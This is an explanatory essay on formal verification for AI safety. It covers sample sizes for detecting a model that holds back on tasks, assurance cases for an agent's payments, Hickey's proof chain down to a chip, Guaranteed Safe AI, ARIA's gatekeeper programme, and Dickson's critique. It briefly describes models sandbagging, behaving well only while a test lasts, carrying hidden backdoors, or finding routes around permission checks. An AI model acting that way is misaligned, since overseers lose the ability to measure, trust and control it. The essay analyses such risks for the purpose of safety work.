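It is hard to see what theorem could rule out a model holding back on a task. The theorem would have to compare what the model did with what it could have done, and no one has a formula for the latter. The developer has to compare many runs, because in a single run a model that holds back on a difficult task looks much like one that tries and fails.

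How many runs such a comparison needs is a matter of statistics. If each group has n independent items and the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the typical random error in the difference is

√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

With rates of 10 and 16 percent and 100 items in each group, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 items in each group, the standard error is 1.1 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

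Measurement can also support a claim that something doesn't happen, but only up to a limit. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/N. A thousand clean runs therefore suggest that failures occur in less than about 0.3 percent of similar runs. They provide little evidence about unusual situations, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The result applies only to the model version tested, so a new version needs new runs.

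Formal methods can still help with the experiment. A program can check that both groups of tasks had the same tests and time limits, and someone could prove that the scoring code counts every item once. Such a proof would make the measurement more reliable, but it wouldn't prove anything about the model's effort.

### Recording both kinds of evidence

Many important claims need both kinds of evidence, and engineers in other fields have a standard way of combining them, called an assurance case. This document states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each and the reasons they together support the main claim. Assurance cases about safety are usually called safety cases, and British regulators require them from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

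For the claim "the agent never makes a payment without a person's approval", an assurance case might contain the following:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, every payment uses its own approval. | Lean proof of `start`, `keep` and `safe` | The rule isn't the one people wanted. |
| The payment service behaves like the model. | Random tests against `step`, and replays of the live log | No test or log includes a slow bank. |
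| Money leaves the account only through the service. | Daily comparison of the bank statement with `paid` | A payment outside the service shows up a day late. |
| Only a person can approve a request. | Proof about the permission rules, and attempts by testers to get around them | The agent finds a route that the testers didn't try. |
| People notice when a request is wrong. | Trials with deliberately wrong requests | People pay less attention on an ordinary day. |

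Proofs make up all of the evidence for the model, part of the evidence for the permission rules, and none of the rest. The last row can only contain a rate. Suppose that testers slip 200 requests for a hotel in the wrong city into people's normal work, and that people approve 12 of them. The proof still holds, but 6 percent of the wrong requests got through. If "approval" means that the person wanted this payment, the claim can no longer use the word "never". The company can either claim less, for instance that every payment has a recorded approval, or change the approval screen to show the city in large letters and repeat the trial.

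The last column is useful when something changes. If the company switches to a bank that often takes a minute to answer, the proof about the model still holds, but the evidence that the service matches the model no longer covers normal operation. Someone has to rerun the tests with slow replies, which would show that the service resends a payment after thirty seconds.

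## Could proofs about parts guarantee that a whole AI system is safe?

Two proofs join when the first establishes everything that the second assumes. Suppose one theorem shows that a GPU kernel delivers G₁ whenever its assumptions A₁ hold, and another shows that the serving software delivers G₂ whenever A₂ holds. If G₁ implies A₂, they form a chain:

A₁ ⟹ G₁ ⟹ A₂ ⟹ G₂

Then only A₁ needs further support. If G₁ does not fully imply A₂, the missing assumptions join the trusted base. Vosti's two-part proof has this form, although a person has to confirm the middle step.

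Theorems from different teams seldom fit together so well. Take the network with two inputs whose margin is at least 0.02, and suppose that LARK had verified the GPU kernels that run it. Both theorems treat numbers as exact, but the GPU rounds them, so together they still don't rule out a wrong label. To close the gap, someone has to prove a limit δ on the difference between the exact margin m and the margin m̂ that the GPU computes:

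m ≥ 0.02 and |m̂ − m| ≤ δ and δ < 0.02 ⟹ m̂ > 0

For a network this small, δ is less than a millionth, but in a language model the worst-case error grows through dozens of layers and may well exceed the margin.

Parts that exchange messages raise another difficulty, because each may depend on the other. Suppose a payment service sends valid requests if the bank's replies are always valid, and the bank sends valid replies if the requests are always valid. Both statements are true even if both sides send invalid messages from the start, so together they don't prove that the messages are valid. The proof has to show that if every message so far was valid, the next one is too. No invalid message comes before the first one, so by induction every message is valid.

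### From an application to a chip

Hickey has tried to build such a chain from application software down to a chip. Five AI agents, running on consumer subscriptions, built the system in seven days at the end of a five-week project in July and August 2026. It consists of a compiler, a small program that switches between tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor, arithmetic units and a switch that routes data. Hickey published a theorem about such switches in 1990. The theorem certifies the routing schedule that controls the chip's switch, and Lean has now checked that schedule.

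Every step in the chain has a named checker. Lean checks that the circuit descriptions it generates meet their specifications. From those descriptions down to the list of logic gates, the project uses an automated solver to check equivalence. Lean can't do these checks because no public tool could translate general Verilog, the language that chip-design software reads, into Lean. A different agent built each of the project's three checkers, and the checkers disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them.

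However, the first link covers less than half of the chip. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from Lean. The agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. In the revised design that went to the manufacturer, by Hickey's count, 12.9 percent of the logic cells came from Lean and 61.9 percent came from the agents' Verilog, which includes the processor. Chip-design software added the rest, mostly to repair timing. The equivalence checks can show that the gates match the agents' Verilog, but not that the Verilog is correct.

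Hickey's method allows a theorem to depend on an unproved assumption only if the theorem's statement includes the assumption and labels it as either work still to do or a question for another field, such as semiconductor physics. Any project with a trusted base could use that rule. The physical end of this chain is untested because the first chips aren't expected until May 2027. The chain also doesn't cover the layer whose behaviour is hardest to specify, since none of the components Hickey lists is a trained network.

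### Guaranteed Safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal would extend the chain beyond the machine to its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict safety standards. The guarantee has three ingredients. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound. In its probabilistic form, the guarantee for a system A and a specification S might be

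∀ W ∈ 𝓦: Pr_W(A violates S) ≤ ε

where 𝓦 is the set of world models that remain plausible and ε is the acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set by deliberation. The formula doesn't require anyone to understand how A works, so the AI itself can remain opaque.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests can't provide such a bound for a capable system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, and a system that recognises a test can behave well only while the test lasts. Powerful AI will also change the conditions in which it works, so past tests will predict its behaviour less well. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has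 since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

They don't insist on a perfect version of each ingredient, and rank the options on three scales:

| Ingredient | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, levels 0 to 5 | None, or a simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have audited | Models proved to agree with physics, or a proof for every possible world |
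| Specification, levels 0 to 7 | None, or the impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier, levels 0 to 10 | Nothing, or a few improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Such a verifier at least establishes how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked. On these scales, the rule about hotel payments is a level 3 specification and its Lean proof is a level 9 verifier. The models within one system can also be at different levels, such as a precise model of its sensors and a cruder one of the people around it.

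People are the hardest part to model, but the world model can permit a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Suppose a delivery robot can stop within half a second and travels at most 0.4 metres while braking. If people move at no more than 3 metres per second, someone can cover at most 1.5 metres in that time. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 1.9 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever a person comes within 2 metres will stop before they touch. The proof covers any movement within that speed limit, even if the person turns round or jumps at the robot.

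But such a robot hardly moves in a crowd, and the proof fails if the floor is icy, if someone sprints, or if someone steps out from a corner one metre away. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks the model's assumptions during the journey and switches the car to a backup system when they fail. The backup has fewer safety rules and a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

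### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023) starts from the view that society can't rely on a powerful AI's good intentions, but can refuse any design or program that comes without a proof. Finding a program and a proof that it is safe may take a very capable AI, but people don't have to trust that AI because they can check the proof with a few hundred lines of code that they can write and inspect themselves.

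The plan that Dalrymple and colleagues describe begins with simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs use the proofs of the parts. The plan responds to attacks that have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In a RowHammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the next row. A formal model that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover this attack.

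The first products could be fairly simple, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, or an AI chip that works only in one place or for a limited time. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace some trained networks with ordinary code, which is easier to verify. An AI would write this code directly or extract it from the network.

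### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led it at first and is now its technical adviser. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

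In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann explains why that aim has changed. AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities planned for the specialised ones. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. ARIA dropped the planned second phase on physical systems, saying that events had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can run a similar AI without one.

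The programme, now under Ammann, concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, waterworks and similar sites. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed open funding for cybersecurity, alongside theory projects that had finished or were under way. The change leaves the boldest claim of 2024 without the demonstration that was supposed to support it, though ARIA's reasons for the change don't include a finding that a proof about a physical system is impossible.

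### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't cause the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars to fail, but no proof covered the landing itself. In one analysis of Mars missions that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20 percent of the risk of failure, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk. Proofs that drones can't crash would be worth a lot of money, and Dickson takes their absence as evidence that nobody knows how to produce them.

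Dickson argues, for example, that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect understanding of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting these data is often the most expensive part of modelling and deserves more than a footnote.

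One answer is that a safety proof often needs a bound, not a simulation, as with the robot. Another is to prove something narrower. A comment on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the body. The machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a review board, and the proof would cover only the machine's software and locks. The board would still make the biological judgment, and could get it wrong. But Dickson's objection does apply to another proof the same paper envisages, that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a set bound, because that proof would need to account for the biology.

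In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes further and says that the broader proposal would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Guarantees with a probability

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a guarantee can allow for errors in its own world model. If the world departs from the model with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

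(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over a thousand steps, this is only 37 percent with ε = 0.001, but 99.9 percent with ε = 0.000001. The formula shows how accurate a model must be for a long task, but someone still has to justify ε, usually by collecting data.

For random events inside the model, a bound can hold however long the system runs. Ammann hopes that AI will find certificates of this kind for systems that contain neural networks. One type is a function V that gives each state a number of at least zero and satisfies

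V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

E[V(next state) | x] ≤ V(x) for every state x

The second line means V never rises on average. Since V is at least 1 in any unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching one can't exceed V's starting value. If the system starts at V = 0.001, the risk is at most 0.1 percent. A neural network can search for V, and a simpler program then only has to confirm the two conditions.

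Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts only if the failures are independent. Two detectors that each miss one person in a thousand would then both miss one in a million. But if fog blinds both, the second detector adds little.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but thought major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. For software security, that forecast already looks wrong. AI agents have proved security properties of more than a hundred libraries, and they now write many of the formal models too. But an agent modelling software has the program's complete text and can run the program to test the model. No such text exists for a biological virus or a crowd of voters, so this progress does much less to weaken Dickson's doubts about modelling them.

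It is also unclear how much cheaper verification has become. Hickey's project measured how much verification added to the cost of development, but withdrew the figure the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A synthesiser might contain a hidden circuit, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which system is answering. Hickey's project traced all 288 flip-flops from Lean to the chip's layout file, but that doesn't establish that a physical chip matches the file. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it, so that it can no longer identify itself as the proved machine. Dickson expects that people would still need continual physical inspections, which AI companies might refuse. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's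 open questions.

### The obstacles of 2016

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists several of these difficulties among the main obstacles to proofs about AI. The obstacles include the limited power of verification tools, the lack of specifications, and the difficulty of describing systems that learn and modelling the environment.

The tools have improved most. Network verifiers are faster, and agents now write very long proofs. Certified bounds now describe some of a trained network's behavior, but mainly for small networks or small changes to the input.

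Some whole systems have become easier to specify, though many of their parts have not. Nobody has a formal definition of a person in a camera image, but "never hit anyone while moving" is easy to define for a robot. Dalrymple and colleagues describe later work by Seshia, who starts with the rule for the whole system and works out what each part must do. In the delivery robot, the network that detects people must report everyone within 2 metres. This requirement is clear, but so far only tests can show how often a network meets it. The approach doesn't help with properties such as honesty, which nobody has formally defined even for the whole system.

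Modelling the environment has changed least. Engineers can model a motor or a road well, and can set bounds on how a pedestrian might behave, but they have no comparable way to model the effects of a persuasive message.

### Facts, and the meaning of "guarantee"

Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson calls a failure rate derived from a model of a physical system an estimate, not a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proved limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, even though it holds only relative to a world model. The two sides could agree on every fact about the delivery robot and still disagree about whether to call it guaranteed safe. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to save lives by making cars and drones safer, but objects to presenting them as proof that a car won't crash. The objection seems fair, because people who hear that a system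 is "guaranteed safe" are unlikely to ask which model the guarantee refers to.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether a model of people or biology can be broad enough to include what actually happens and still narrow enough to let the AI do anything useful. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. The inference is weak because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every such route.

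The sides also disagree about how much protection narrow guarantees would give. A verified firewall can stop an attack that reaches it, but not a message that persuades an employee to hand over a password. In an American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA's latest call for proposals invited some teams to build and verify security-critical systems and others to attack them. Their results could show how far proofs protect a computer network, but would provide little evidence about protection against pathogens or misinformation.
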